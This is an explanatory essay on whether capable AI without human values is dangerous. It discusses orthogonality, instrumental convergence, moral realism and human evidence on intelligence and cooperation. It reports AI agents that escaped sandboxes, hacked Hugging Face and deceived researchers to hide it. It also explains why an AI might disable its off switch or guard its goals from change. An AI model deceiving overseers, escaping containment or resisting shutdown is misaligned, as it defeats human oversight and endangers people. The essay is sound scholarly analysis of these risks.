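# Is a general intelligence dangerous unless it shares human values? The arguments and the comparison with human harm

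## What the claim says and the terms it uses

In the philosophy and safety of artificial intelligence (AI), some people argue that any sufficiently capable mind, human or artificial, endangers people when its values do not match theirs. The mathematician Alan Turing suggested in 1951 that intelligent machines would at some stage take control, and the philosopher Nick Bostrom set out an influential version of the argument in his 2014 book *Superintelligence*. In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Yudkowsky and Soares (2025) claim that if any group builds an AI far smarter than humans using present methods, every person on Earth will die.

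Humans are a useful test of the claim because they are general intelligences, and no two people have exactly the same values. Neighbours disagree about religion, eating meat, money and noise, yet most live side by side for decades without disaster. This raises the question of why an AI with different values would be especially dangerous.

One answer is that human disagreements are shallow. In *Won't AIs care at least a little about humans?*, an online supplement to their book, Yudkowsky and Soares write that people "invisibly share an enormous reef of values". Two neighbours who quarrel about a fence both dislike pain, get bored, and want their children to live. An AI might share none of these values. It might care, in some sense, about people getting what they want, and so grant every wish, including the first wish for humanity's destruction.

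Another answer is that neighbours may keep the peace because of rough equality, meaning that none of them is strong enough to safely ignore what the others, or the police, might do in return. If shared values keep people safe, the danger comes from minds that lack them, but if rough equality keeps people safe, a human with enough power is dangerous too, even one who shares those values.

### The terms

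General intelligence is the ability to learn and solve problems across many domains, including new ones. A nurse can use it to learn to keep a shop's accounts or to work out why a tap is dripping. The chess program Stockfish outplays every human but lacks general intelligence because it can do nothing else. Hendrycks and colleagues (2025), in *A Definition of AGI*, use the versatility and skill of a well-educated adult as the standard for artificial general intelligence (AGI), because humans are the only existing example to measure against. *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (2026) disputes this example, arguing that human thinking is not really general either. This is a fair objection if "general" means able to do everything. The claim about danger requires only something closer to what *Smart Enough to Go Extinct?* (2026) calls a "meta-capability", an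 ability that helps its owner to acquire other abilities, as it helped humans to settle in nearly every climate.

The philosophers Bales, D'Alessandro and Kirk-Giannini point out in *Artificial Intelligence* that the usual argument doesn't assume that an AI is conscious or that there is a single thing called general intelligence. It depends on the AI being highly skilled at tasks that help to gain power. A superintelligence, an AI that far exceeds the best humans in nearly every kind of thinking, would be extremely good at these tasks.

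An agent is a system that chooses actions to bring about some outcomes rather than others. A taxi driver who meets a closed road and takes another is an agent. *The Problem*, by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which Soares heads, explains that the chess program Stockfish is one too. If an opponent blocks its plan, Stockfish switches to another plan for winning, and nothing the opponent does will make it try less hard. A system can therefore be an agent without being generally intelligent. The AI industry uses the word "agent" more narrowly. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes AI agents as systems that can act in the world with limited human oversight.

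A final goal is something an agent wants for its own sake, and an instrumental goal is something it wants because it helps with another goal. If a woman saves for a train ticket to see her grandchildren, seeing them is the final goal, and the savings and the ticket are instrumental. She would stop caring about the ticket if the grandchildren moved in next door. Power is the ability to bring about what one wants, even when others resist. For example, a landlord has power over tenants who have nowhere else to go.

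An AI is aligned when its goals and conduct fit human values well enough for people to accept the results. An AI can follow instructions and still not be aligned. For example, a babysitter asked to get the children into bed by eight might do it by telling them that something in the garden eats children who stay up. She would have done what the parents asked, but in a way they would not accept.

Even the people most worried about AI have not settled how closely its values must match ours. In an essay on MIRI's site, Yudkowsky sets a very low bar for the outcome he would settle for: "if there are any survivors, you solved alignment". Yet the supplement to the book imagines a superintelligence that has every human value except a liking for novelty, and so repeats the same "best" day for ever. This thought experiment illustrates how much might be lost if one value were missing, though the supplement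 adds that so near a miss is unlikely in practice.

### How developers make today's AI, and what it can do

A language model begins by learning to predict human-written text. It sees the start of a passage and guesses how it continues, and the training process adjusts the numbers inside the model so that later guesses improve. After enough text it can continue an argument, a recipe or a computer program. Developers then train it further to act as an assistant or an agent. Nobody writes its behaviour line by line, which is why Amodei, in *The Adolescence of Technology*, likens the work to growing something more than to building it. (Dario Amodei heads Anthropic, one of the leading AI companies.)

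In reinforcement learning, a system attempts a task and receives a score, called a reward, and training then makes high-scoring behaviour more likely. The designer does not specify how to do the task. For example, a model that writes software might earn reward each time its program passes a set of tests. Many rounds of this can make a model good at pursuing a result through a long series of steps, but they also strengthen any behaviour that passes the tests, whether or not the designer intended it.

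At the end of 2026 nobody has yet built a superintelligence, and AI systems are strongest at tasks where a computer can check the answer. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, tested public models for METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI. They measured each model's "time horizon", the length of task, in hours of skilled human work, that it completes half the time. In METR's original results that length doubled every four months, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), and the update, which adds much longer tasks, finds that some abilities are still growing exponentially. Models are weaker at tasks that need judgement. METR also asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its staff found none of them useful, Newsroom America reports. Hong (2026),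 in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, gave six models real tasks from the research group Epoch AI, and none met the standard that the group expects of its employees. AI is nonetheless speeding up AI development. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, report METR's estimate that Anthropic makes progress about twice as fast as it used to, and that perhaps 80 per cent of the gain comes from AI. The estimate ranges from 1.3 to 3 times the old pace, and outsiders can check little of it because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026).

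### Four readings of "inherently dangerous"

The phrase covers at least four claims of very different strength, and much of the disagreement comes from people defending one claim and attacking another.

(a) *Every general intelligence without human values will do grave harm.* A single counterexample refutes this, and it is easy to imagine a general intelligence whose only final goal is to do nothing. Ordinary people are also counterexamples if "without human values" covers any departure from what other people value, since billions of them have lived and died without doing grave harm. If the phrase means lacking nearly everything humans care about, humans are not evidence for or against the claim.

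(b) *Most such intelligences would do grave harm unless somebody made a special effort to prevent it.* Much depends on whether "most" refers to all possible minds or to the minds that companies will actually train, on human writing and for paying customers. Bales and colleagues credit the AI researcher Ben Goertzel with the point that safety depends on the goals these systems really develop. To refute (b), one would have to show that ordinary training reliably produces AIs that leave people unharmed even when they could get away with harming them. Such evidence is hard to collect in advance. MIRI argues that good behaviour from an AI with no real chance of a takeover (the seizure of lasting control over humanity, by an AI or by people using AI) reveals little about an AI that has one. That may well be right, but it also means that defenders of (b) must rely more on argument than on observation.

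(c) *Danger arises only when different values combine with ambitious goals, much greater power and weak restraints.* Two kinds of evidence would count against this, and human history is a place to look for both. One is grave harm where a condition was missing, such as between parties of equal strength. The other is a long record of ambitious, dominant and unrestrained agents who left people with other values in peace.

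(d) *Such an intelligence could do grave harm.* This could be refuted only by showing that the intelligence would be incapable of such harm, for instance because cleverness gives little power in a world that runs on factories and armies. It is the weakest of the four claims, and it leaves open how likely the harm is. It is already true of humans, including any surgeon operating on a patient.

Yudkowsky and Soares hold (b) with high confidence. MIRI's research leadership puts the chance of human extinction above 90 per cent if governments do not step in. Yudkowsky and Soares's thesis is narrower than their book's title suggests. It covers AI built with "anything remotely like current techniques", and Yudkowsky says that alignment is possible in principle. Lawfare's review of the book objects that the thesis depends on three open questions: how hard alignment is, whether a misaligned AI would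 succeed in overthrowing humanity, and what happens before anyone builds the first superhuman system. A reassuring answer to either of the first two would be enough to refute (b) in its confident form.

Amodei is more moderate. He denies that misalignment is inevitable, "or even probable, from first principles", but counts it as a real risk because training keeps producing behaviour that nobody intended. The sceptics include Yann LeCun, who won the Turing Award for his work on neural networks, and Michael I. Jordan, a pioneer of machine learning. LeCun is not worried "at all" about AI wiping out humanity, as Forlini reported in *AI 'godfather' Yann LeCun has 'zero concerns' about human extinction* (2026). Jordan calls superintelligence a science-fiction term in Cerf's interview *Michael I. Jordan on AI* (2026).

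Both sceptics were responding to an incident in July 2026, when AI agents that OpenAI was testing hacked another AI company, Hugging Face. LeCun says that the agents did what OpenAI had asked of them and that the sandboxes, the closed environments meant to hold them, were leaky. Jordan blames bad engineering practice. Judging what such an incident shows requires distinguishing danger from harm. Danger depends on what an agent can do and how likely it is to do it, while harm is what has already happened. A bridge with a cracked girder is dangerous even on days when traffic crosses safely. Likewise, the lack of a catastrophe so far does not prove that AI is safe, nor does one break-in prove that it is dangerous. If LeCun and Jordan are right about the cause, the incident gives little support to (a) or (b). It fits (c) rather well, because a leaky sandbox is a weak restraint.

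None of the four readings requires malice, either. Stockfish captures pieces without hating them. MIRI compares people under an indifferent superintelligence to crabgrass at a construction site, which the builders destroy without a thought. This complicates the comparison with humans, because hatred, revenge and cruelty have driven a lot of human violence, and an AI might have none of them. Whether that would make it less dangerous depends on how much harm indifference can do by itself.

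### The argument, premise by premise

Carlsmith (2021), in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, split the worry about power-seeking AI into six premises, which lets a reader accept some and doubt others. The claim about shared values comes apart in a similar way:

1. Intelligence does not guarantee good goals.
2. Most goals reward gaining power.
3. Greater intelligence brings power.
4. The powerful harm the weak when their interests conflict.
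5. Only shared values would prevent this.

Therefore a sufficiently capable general intelligence that does not share human values endangers people.

Premise 1 is a modest form of the orthogonality thesis, the claim that almost any level of intelligence can go with almost any final goal. This alone doesn't imply danger, since a highly intelligent agent might care only about collecting stamps. Premise 2 gives a reason to expect even that agent to compete with humans. It rests on instrumental convergence, the claim that agents with very different final goals have reason to pursue the same instrumental ones, such as survival and resources. Premise 3 adds that the agent would win, and premise 4 concerns what losing would be like. Because premise 2 is limited to "most" cases, the argument cannot establish (a). It can establish at most (b), or (c) if the other premises hold only under certain conditions.

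People who differ only moderately about each of the five premises can end up very far apart on the conclusion. If someone gives each premise a 95 per cent chance of being true, assuming the ones before it are true, the chance that all five are true is about 77 per cent. At 80 per cent per premise it falls to about 33 per cent, and at 60 per cent to about 8 per cent. According to Bales and colleagues, Carlsmith himself later put the chance of an AI catastrophe by 2070 at more than 10 per cent. The total danger could be higher than the chance that all five premises are true, because harm might arrive by a route that skips a step. Amodei, for example, thinks an AI could turn destructive without any general drive for power.

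The list also assumes that somebody builds the AI and lets it act. MIRI concedes that an AI deep underground with no network connection could be harmless, but argues that nobody will keep one there because it would be useless. Bales and colleagues treat deployment as a separate question and give several reasons why people might deploy a dangerous system: some will not take the danger seriously, competition encourages companies and governments to rush, and an AI may look safe during development but behave differently afterwards.

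Premise 5 matters most to a claim about *values*, and it can fail in two ways. Something other than shared values might restrain the powerful, such as law, fear of retaliation, or the profits of trade. Or shared values might not be enough. Nielsen (2025), in *ASI existential risk*, argues that the fundamental danger is the power that superintelligence would confer, whether or not the AI escapes control. On that view, an AI could share its owner's values perfectly and still endanger everyone the owner wanted to harm.

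## Whether intelligence determines what an agent wants

The first premise, that intelligence does not guarantee good goals, goes back to the eighteenth-century Scottish philosopher David Hume, who thought that beliefs alone cannot move anyone to act. A man may believe that the last bus leaves in five minutes, but he will run for it only if he wants to get home. Reasoning cannot give him that desire, though it can show him the quickest way to the stop.

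*The Superintelligent Will* (Bostrom, 2012) makes a similar claim about machines, called the orthogonality thesis: "Intelligence and final goals are orthogonal axes along which possible agents ...". Bostrom pictures a graph with intelligence on one axis and final goals on the other. Nearly every point on it represents an agent that could exist in principle, such as a superintelligence that cares only about counting the grains of sand on the island of Boracay.

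Bostrom uses "intelligence" to mean skill at prediction, planning and finding means to ends, not a sense of what is worth wanting. He illustrates the difference with the philosopher Derek Parfit's example of a man who minds pain as much as anyone but never cares about pain that is due on a future Tuesday. This man would choose agony next Tuesday over a mild ache on Wednesday. Parfit thought him irrational. Bostrom takes no side on that, because the man could still be an excellent planner, and planning is what makes an agent effective.

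Bostrom's "more or less" allows for exceptions. Armstrong, then his colleague at Oxford, writes in *General Purpose Intelligence* that the thesis, "taken literally, is false". An agent that wants to be stupid will not stay intelligent for long, and one that needs twenty years to check what its goal is will never get anything done. Armstrong sets such cases aside and defends a narrower claim that highly intelligent agents can exist with more or less any final goal, as long as the goal is not cripplingly complex and does not refer to the agent's own intelligence. He argues that anyone who denies this must believe that, for at least one such goal, no training could ever produce an intelligent system that pursued it, and a rich society with a million years and every incentive would fail to build one. That is hard to believe of a goal as simple as counting sand.

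Hume's theory supports the thesis, but Bostrom does not need it. Even if some beliefs do motivate people by themselves, so that anyone who really grasps that cruelty is wrong has some desire to avoid it, a very intelligent agent might have a stronger conflicting desire, or might never form the belief.

According to the thesis, intelligence alone makes an agent neither kind nor hostile. Someone who expects a machine to turn on its makers simply because it is clever makes the same mistake as someone who expects it to be good for that reason. Bostrom assigns no probabilities to the points on his graph, and he adds in a footnote that the thesis does not imply that designers could easily give a superintelligence whatever goal they chose. He does think a simple goal, such as counting sand, would be easier to build than a humanlike set of values, but that is a separate engineering claim that the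 thesis does not establish.

### Where a wish to dominate would come from

Some of the best-known sceptics about AI takeover also start by separating intelligence from goals. In 2019 LeCun and the neuroscientist Tony Zador wrote in Scientific American's *Don’t Fear the Terminator* that intelligence "does not generate the drive for domination, any more than horns do". They argue that people confuse the two because they evolved together in humans. Our primate ancestors were often violent and lived in groups where cleverness helped them win rank and leave offspring, so natural selection linked intelligence with ambition and a survival instinct. AI systems never went through natural selection, so LeCun and Zador conclude that nothing has given them those instincts.

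Zador and LeCun find support in other intelligent animals. Female Asian elephants live in close, cooperative groups without a clear hierarchy, while the males often fight for dominance because only the strongest get to mate. Since the sexes hardly differ in intelligence, they think the urge to dominate depends more on testosterone than on intelligence. LeCun's favourite example is the orangutan, which is intelligent, mostly solitary and, he says, has no wish to dominate anybody. In an interview for TIME's *Yann LeCun*, he claimed, without giving figures, that there is "no correlation between being intelligent and wanting to take over", even among humans.

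The psychologist Steven Pinker makes much the same case. In a passage quoted by *Fear our new robot overlords* (2016), he writes that takeover stories "project a parochial alpha-male psychology onto the concept of intelligence", whereas goals are "extraneous to the intelligence itself". In an extract from his book *Enlightenment Now* in Popular Science's *We’re told to fear robots*, he blames the fear on a "muzzy conception of intelligence", which treats intelligence as a magic potion. On that view, humans have more of it than animals do, and robots will have more than humans.

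This argument answers the claim that intelligence produces ambition, but it doesn't show that people have nothing to fear from a machine they build. *The Selfish Machine* describes a more hopeful version, in which humans might have reason to fear an intelligence that evolved in a distant galaxy, but not one that they made themselves. If goals are separate from intelligence, however, the absence of an evolved drive doesn't determine what other goals a machine will have. Zador and LeCun write that "intelligence can serve whatever goals we set for it", which is reassuring only if people set the right goals and the machine ends up with them. Language models also learn from the writing of humans, who did evolve, so they are less removed from natural selection than the machines of 2019 were.

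In an online exchange reproduced in *Debate on Instrumental Convergence between LeCun, Russell, Bengio, Zador, and More*, the computer scientist Stuart Russell replied that an AI could do harm without any wish to dominate. His example is a robot that is rewarded only for fetching coffee and has no built-in hatred, love of power or survival instinct. A human nearby might switch it off, and the robot has a button that disables the human. If the chance of being switched off is one in a thousand, a robot that leaves the human alone delivers the coffee 999 times in 1,000, while one that presses the button delivers it every time. Because only coffee earns reward, pressing the button is the better plan, and it would still be better if the chance were one in a million.

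LeCun did not dispute the arithmetic. He answered that nobody clever enough to build such a machine would give it "moronic objectives with no safeguards", just as no car maker would leave out the brakes. Zador questioned whether attacking people would be the best plan in the real world, where they can fight back. He added that a robot too strong to fear them would have countless gentler ways to protect its off switch. That last point did not reassure Russell, because a machine that nobody can switch off is one of the outcomes he wants to avoid.

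LeCun then said that Facebook, his employer at the time, had stopped choosing posts to maximise clicks once problems appeared, which he thought showed that people can correct an objective. Russell took the same fact as proof that competent engineers do put the wrong objective into a powerful system. The example supports both of them, since Facebook chose the wrong objective and then changed it, but the worry about a superintelligence is that it might not allow the change. Yoshua Bengio, who shared the Turing Award with LeCun, thought the dispute came down to whether people can handle the gap between an AI's objective and their own values. He thought LeCun and Zador might be content with a 99.9 per cent chance of success, while Russell was not.

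By then the dispute was no longer about alpha males. LeCun's confidence had come to depend on the competence of engineers, which fits awkwardly with the account of the Hugging Face incident he gave Forlini. If those agents merely did what OpenAI had asked, the same is true of the coffee robot. He blamed the leaky sandboxes. A sandbox is a different safeguard from a well-written objective, so he has not contradicted himself, but in his own view a leading company had failed to put adequate safeguards in place.

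### Understanding a wish and caring about it

The coffee robot seems unintelligent, since one might think a truly intelligent machine would know that nobody wants coffee if someone has to die for it. *'Godfather of AI' explains how humanity could end* (Ma, 2026) reports a September 2026 interview in which Geoffrey Hinton, the third winner of that Turing Award, considered this idea. Hinton imagined an AI told to reduce carbon dioxide in the atmosphere. A moderately intelligent agent would notice that people produce the gas and conclude that the best plan is to get rid of them. A really smart one would also ask why people gave the instruction. It would see that they wanted a better world to live in, and so probably did not mean for it to get rid of them.

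The example so far supports the sceptics, since it suggests that the over-literal servant causes a catastrophe because it fails to understand, and that more intelligence would fix this. But Hinton says a more intelligent AI might be safer if its main concern were human well-being, whereas at present AIs' "main concern is to achieve whatever goal you give them".

An agent can understand what people mean without caring about carrying it out. A tax lawyer may know what parliament meant by a law better than most of the members who voted for it, and use that knowledge to find a way round the law for her client. Explaining parliament's intention to her again would not change what she does. Similarly, an AI could work out that people wanted a world to live in and treat this as one more fact about them, like their height. Greater intelligence makes an AI better at doing what people mean if it cares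 about that, but otherwise may only help it see which of its plans people would try to stop.

The Hugging Face incident gives some reason to take the distinction seriously. According to Ma, the agents were told to work out how to exploit a software flaw, and they worked together and deceived the researchers to hide what they had done. Hiding something is useful only if somebody would object to it, so the agents probably knew what the researchers wanted. The philosopher Maarten Boudry accepts that AI systems can copy the behaviour of deceptive humans, and finds this worrying enough, but denies that they deceive to serve a selfish goal. In *What Does AI Want?*, he complains that the word "goal" covers two different things, and that in evolved creatures it means fixed drives that hold in every situation and belong to a coherent self. He may be right about the inner life of these systems, but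 the agents still misled the researchers, and a system can be an agent without any selfish drive, as Stockfish is.

### Whether a superintelligence would think better of its goals

The philosophers Vincent Müller and Michael Cannon think that the argument for danger uses the word "intelligence" in two senses. Its defenders describe a mind that surpasses humans at everything when they argue that superintelligence would be uncontrollable, but they mean only skill at achieving goals when they argue that such a mind could have any goal. They argue that because humans reason about ethics, a machine that surpassed humans at everything would surpass them at that too. It would recognize that killing everyone to make paperclips is wrong, and would do something else instead.

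Müller and Cannon imagine a superintelligence built to win at the board game Go. Defenders of the argument suppose that it could work out that it cannot win if someone turns it off, and even that killing all humans would improve its chances. It seems arbitrary to suppose that it could reason this far but could not ask whether winning at Go is worth killing everyone.

Häggström (2021), in *AI, orthogonality and the Müller-Cannon instrumental vs general intelligence distinction*, replies that the machine could ask the question but would use its current goal to answer it. An agent needs a standard to compare two goals. If a paperclip-making AI wonders whether it would do better to preserve ecosystems, its standard is still paperclips, so it would consider which goal would lead to more of them. That is nearly always the old goal. The Go machine can likewise consider the sentence "killing all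 humans has negative utility". If "negative utility" means fewer wins at Go, the sentence is false, and greater intelligence would make the machine less likely to believe it.

The biologist Patrik Lindenfors asked Häggström why such a clever AI could not rise above its narrow view. Häggström answered that if it did, its goal must have been something like "make paperclips until something worthier turns up" all along, rather than to maximise paperclips.

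This argument makes it true by definition that the paperclip machine will keep its goal, so it cannot show whether any real AI would do the same. Häggström concedes that humans are not this fixed in their goals. People try out careers, religions and causes until something suits them, and he thinks it debatable whether they have final goals at all. An AI with similarly unsettled aims might well revise them on reflection. Müller and Cannon would need to show that it would revise them in a way that is good for humans. A capacity for reflection does not establish that, since many people have thought hard about their lives and become worse.

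#### Moral truth

Intelligence might determine what an agent wants if there are moral truths for it to discover. Moral realists hold that some moral claims are true whatever anyone thinks of them. If they are right, a superintelligence might discover that murder is wrong and act accordingly. *AI Risk Skepticism* (Yampolskiy, 2021) lists this idea, "Superintelligence is Benevolence", among the standard objections to worrying about AI. Armstrong traces one version to the philosopher Alan Gewirth, who argued that any agent contradicts itself if it does not respect the freedom and well-being of every other agent. Another version holds that any AI would drift towards certain moralities if it began under some mild constraints.

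Moral truths would protect people from a superintelligence only if such truths exist, the superintelligence finds them, and finding them changes what it does. The third condition is the weak point. Häggström gives two things that "killing everyone is bad" could mean without referring to the machine's own goal. It could mean that killing everyone would break more of the Ten Commandments, or that it would leave less pleasure and more suffering in the world. A Go machine could agree with both statements and still kill everyone, just as an atheist can agree that working on a Sunday breaks a commandment and still work.

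Some philosophers would object that the machine has not made a real moral judgement, because sincerely judging an act to be wrong brings some motivation not to do it. This view is called moral internalism. Leonard Dung (2024), in *Is superintelligence necessarily moral?*, argues that people who take comfort from it misunderstand what it implies, because a superintelligence might not make moral judgements, or the motivation they bring might not outweigh its other motivations. Bostrom had already argued that even if moral facts exist and would motivate anyone who fully understood them, an agent might plan very well but lack whatever faculty that understanding requires.

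Bostrom's reply depends on the possibility of a mind that outdoes the best humans in nearly every kind of thinking but fails at moral thinking in particular. Such a mind is conceivable, and "nearly" leaves room for it, but the reply does concede something to Müller and Cannon. The opposing view has a problem too, because nobody knows whether the moral truth, if there is one, favours human beings. If what matters is the total of pleasure minus suffering, a sufficiently consistent machine might decide to replace humans with something happier.

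#### Changing goals to win trust

An agent could also have selfish reasons to change its goals. Miller, Yampolskiy and Häggström (2020), in *An AGI Modifying Its Utility Function in Violation of the Orthogonality Thesis*, consider an AI that can rewrite its goals and let others see the result. It plays a simple game with a woman called Alice. To use invented numbers, suppose the AI cares only about paperclips, Alice's help would bring it ten, and it promises her a reward that would use up three. Once she has helped, the AI does better by keeping the three. Alice can foresee this, so she refuses to help, and the AI gets nothing. If the AI instead visibly rewrites itself to care more about keeping its promise than about three paperclips, Alice can trust it. She helps and gets her reward, and the AI ends up with seven more paperclips than if it had kept its original goal.

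Miller and colleagues therefore split the orthogonality thesis in two. The strong version is that nearly any level of intelligence can go with nearly any goal in *every* environment. The weak version is that each such pairing is possible in *some* environment. Their examples count only against the strong version. Among many equally powerful AIs in fierce competition, they expect each one to give up almost all of its original goals to get along with the others, until all want nearly the same thing. They expect smaller changes when there are only a few other powerful agents. If the AI is by far the most powerful agent around, it doesn't need to please anyone and the thesis applies in full.

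The pressure to become trustworthy is therefore missing in the situation that people fear most, because it depends on something like the rough equality that may keep human neighbours at peace. It also helps only those whose trust is useful to the agent, so several superintelligences might change their goals to suit one another without considering humans.

### Values that arrive with the knowledge

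The newest of these objections, from August 2026, concerns existing AI systems. In *The Evolutionary Origin of Values*, Heylighen (2026) argues that all values originate in instincts shaped by natural selection. An organism must keep rebuilding itself to stay alive, and selection has removed those that did this badly. The survivors have instincts that help them avoid what would otherwise kill them. An animal spits out a bitter berry because of its taste, without having to be poisoned first. A language model has no body to maintain. It produces text for others and takes its goals from their prompts, so Heylighen concludes that it has no motive of its own to survive or dominate.

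So far this resembles LeCun's argument, but LeCun relies on intelligence being separate from values, which Heylighen denies. He thinks that language models absorbed human values and human knowledge from the same text, and could not have become intelligent otherwise. His reason is the frame problem, which is that any real situation involves far too many facts and possible consequences to examine. Thirty yes-or-no features already allow more than a billion combinations, and ordinary life has many more than thirty. A mind copes by knowing what is relevant, and Heylighen thinks that values supply this knowledge. An agent with only a single goal and a formula to score every possible future would never finish its calculation. On this view the paperclip maximiser is impossible to build, because no physical computer could run it.

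Heylighen has a good case against that formula, but an agent can pursue one goal without calculating everything. Stockfish cannot examine every possible game of chess, so it uses rough estimates to decide which moves deserve attention, and its only goal is still to win. Heylighen could answer that a chessboard is small and orderly, and perhaps a machine does need human sensibilities to deal with a hospital or a family quarrel. Even so, a sense of what is relevant is different from goodwill, since an experienced burglar can tell which windows matter without caring about the people who live there.

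Human writing also records a great deal of greed and spite, and a model that learns values from it will learn those as well. Heylighen seems to accept something like this, since he concludes that the real challenge is to make sure language models apply the ethical values they have learned. He also claims that the models' goals come from their users. In September 2026, however, Bengio wrote in *Why are AI agents lying, cheating and coordinating?* that agents in that year's incidents had "coordinated toward goals nobody had specified", such as launching cyber attacks. If that description is accurate, users' prompts are not the only source of the agents' goals.

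### Possible and likely

Heylighen could be largely right about language models without refuting Bostrom. If one training process produces both the intelligence and the values, the two will tend to go together in the systems it produces, but other combinations remain possible. Showing that a combination is possible does not establish how likely it is. For example, a fair coin can land heads twenty times in a row, but the chance is about one in a million.

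Very few possible goals have any place for human beings, but this doesn't show that an AI will probably have a goal that leaves them out. People discussing AI often make that inference, which would hold if somebody chose the goal at random. One of the objections on Yampolskiy's list is that an AI "is not Pulled at Random from the Mind Design Space", and this is plainly correct. Armstrong, who defends the orthogonality thesis, agrees that a particular team will build each AI by particular methods, which will probably aim at a narrow part of the range of possible goals. For designers, he treats the thesis mainly as a warning that intelligence will not supply good goals by itself. They may fail to give the AI the goal they intended or, as often happens in programming, succeed and find that it was not what they wanted.

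The AI researcher Alex Turner, writing as turntrout, makes a similar complaint about the coffee robot debate in *review of debate on instrumental convergence*. He says nobody involved realised that they should have been debating probabilities. Russell had shown that a certain objective makes it best to disable a human, and LeCun had replied that sensible people would not choose that objective. Neither could determine by reasoning alone how often real training leads to something with the same effect.

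Bostrom thought that an AI's goals might still be predictable. If its designers are competent, their intentions are a guide to its goals. If it began as a copy of a human brain, it might inherit human motives, though he warns that copying or later improvements could corrupt them. Language models fall between these two cases. Their designers choose the training but not the goals that result, and the models take what they have of humans from text rather than from a copied brain. So the orthogonality thesis is enough to refute the claim that a superintelligence *must* be good, but it doesn't show that most superintelligences would do grave harm. That claim needs evidence about how companies train them.

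### Intelligence and conduct among people

Humans offer a partial test, since they vary in intelligence and in how they treat one another. Armstrong's examples of great scientists differed widely in character. Darwin was humane and Newton vindictive. Ted Kaczynski, a gifted mathematician, posted bombs to strangers, and the microbiologist Shirō Ishii ran Japan's programme of lethal experiments on prisoners. These cases show that a brilliant person can be wicked, but not how common this is, because Armstrong chose them for their variety.

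Several studies have looked for a link between intelligence and cooperation. The economist Garett Jones (2008), in *Are smarter groups more cooperative?*, collected prisoner's dilemma experiments run on American students between 1959 and 2003. In this game, two players each choose to cooperate or to betray the other. Both do well if both cooperate, but each is tempted to betray. Jones compared the results with each university's average score on the SAT, the American admissions test, and found that cooperation was 5 to 8 per cent higher for every extra 100 points. He compared universities, not individuals, so something else about the more selective universities might explain the difference.

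In *Intelligence, Personality, and Gains from Cooperation in Repeated Interactions*, Proto, Rustichini and Sofianos (2019) gave people an intelligence test, divided them into higher-scoring and lower-scoring groups, and had the members of each group play repeated games with one another. In the repeated prisoner's dilemma, the higher-scoring and lower-scoring groups began with similar rates of cooperation. Over time, the higher-scoring groups came to cooperate almost fully, while cooperation in the lower-scoring groups declined. Intelligence had a strong effect in games where a quick gain brings a later loss.

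In repeated games like these, even a selfish player can gain by cooperating. Suppose each player earns 3 points when both cooperate and 1 when both betray, and a player who betrays a cooperator earns 5. After every round there is a three-in-four chance of another, so a game lasts four rounds on average. Against a partner who cooperates until betrayed and then always betrays, steady cooperation earns an average of 12 points. Betrayal earns 5 in the first round and 1 in each later round, an average of 8 in total. A selfish player who can think ahead will therefore cooperate. If there is only one round, the same player will betray, because 5 is more than 3. The experiments are consistent with the idea that intelligence makes people better at getting what they want, but they provide no evidence that it makes them want kinder things. The selfish reason to cooperate also disappears when the other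 side is too weak to retaliate.

The pattern for crime is similar but harder to interpret. Frisell, Pawitan and Långström (2012), in *Is the Association between General Cognitive Ability and Violent Crime Caused by Family-Level Confounders?*, used Swedish registers covering about 700,000 men who took an intelligence test at conscription, around age 18. Men with higher scores were less likely to be convicted of a violent crime. The association was −0.19 across all the men, but only −0.10 between full brothers. Roughly half of the apparent effect of intelligence therefore seems to come from what brothers share, such as their parents and home. Convictions are also an imperfect measure of crime, because more intelligent offenders may be harder to catch.

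Character shows even less of a link to intelligence. Psychologists use the name "dark triad" for narcissism, psychopathy and Machiavellianism (a readiness to manipulate others for gain). *A meta-analytic review of the Dark Triad–intelligence connection* (O'Boyle, Forsyth and colleagues, 2013) pooled dozens of samples and found no consistent relation between general mental ability and any of the three traits. This is roughly what one would expect from the orthogonality thesis. It is also a little evidence for LeCun's remark about intelligence and the wish to take over, which he made without offering any.

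This evidence about humans is a poor guide to machines. Human intelligence is linked to schooling, income and a stable home, as the comparison of Swedish brothers suggests, and no AI has had a childhood. Even the cleverest people grow up depending on others who can punish them. People's minds are also far more alike than they suppose. Bostrom compares the political philosopher Hannah Arendt with Benny Hill, a slapstick comedian. The two seem very different, but their brains had the same layered cortex made of the same kinds of cell, and their minds are close together in the space of all possible minds. A correlation measured among humans, whether strong or weak, is therefore little evidence about a very different kind of mind. Bostrom notes that even an intelligent alien would probably have evolved, and so might want food, protect its young and resent cheats. An AI need not care about any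 of those things for their own sake.

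## Whether most goals give an agent reason to seek power

An AI that doesn't value survival or rank for their own sake may still want them as a means to another goal. A missionary, a gambler and a mountaineer have different goals, but all three would want more money and would want to avoid breaking a leg. The second premise rests on the instrumental convergence thesis, according to which AIs with different goals would likewise want some of the same things.

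Omohundro (2008), in *The basic AI drives*, argued that an AI with harmless goals may still do harm. He expected almost any sufficiently advanced system to improve itself, protect its goals from modification, keep itself from harm and acquire resources. He called these tendencies "drives", meaning that they will appear unless designers deliberately counteract them. Bostrom dislikes the word because it suggests an inner urge. For example, people fill in their tax returns to stay out of trouble, but we wouldn't say they have a drive to do it.

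Bostrom writes that certain things would improve an agent's chances of achieving its goal "for a wide range of final goals and a wide range of situations", and he infers that many intelligent agents will probably pursue them. The superintelligence that only wants to count the sand on Boracay would have a reason to avoid being switched off, because the counting would stop. It would also have a reason to prevent anyone from rewriting its goal, because if it cared about clouds instead, it would no longer count the sand. More cameras and computers would let it count faster and check its count. It would have reason to want all of these things even without greed or a fear of death. Bostrom expects the pattern to become clearer as intelligence increases, because a more intelligent agent is more likely to notice what would help it.

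For software, keeping the same goal may matter more than survival. If a program can copy itself, deleting one copy does little to hinder its goal while another copy is still pursuing it. Bostrom allows that an agent might sometimes want to change its goals, for instance to become more compassionate or to drop part of a goal that takes up a lot of storage and will hardly ever matter.

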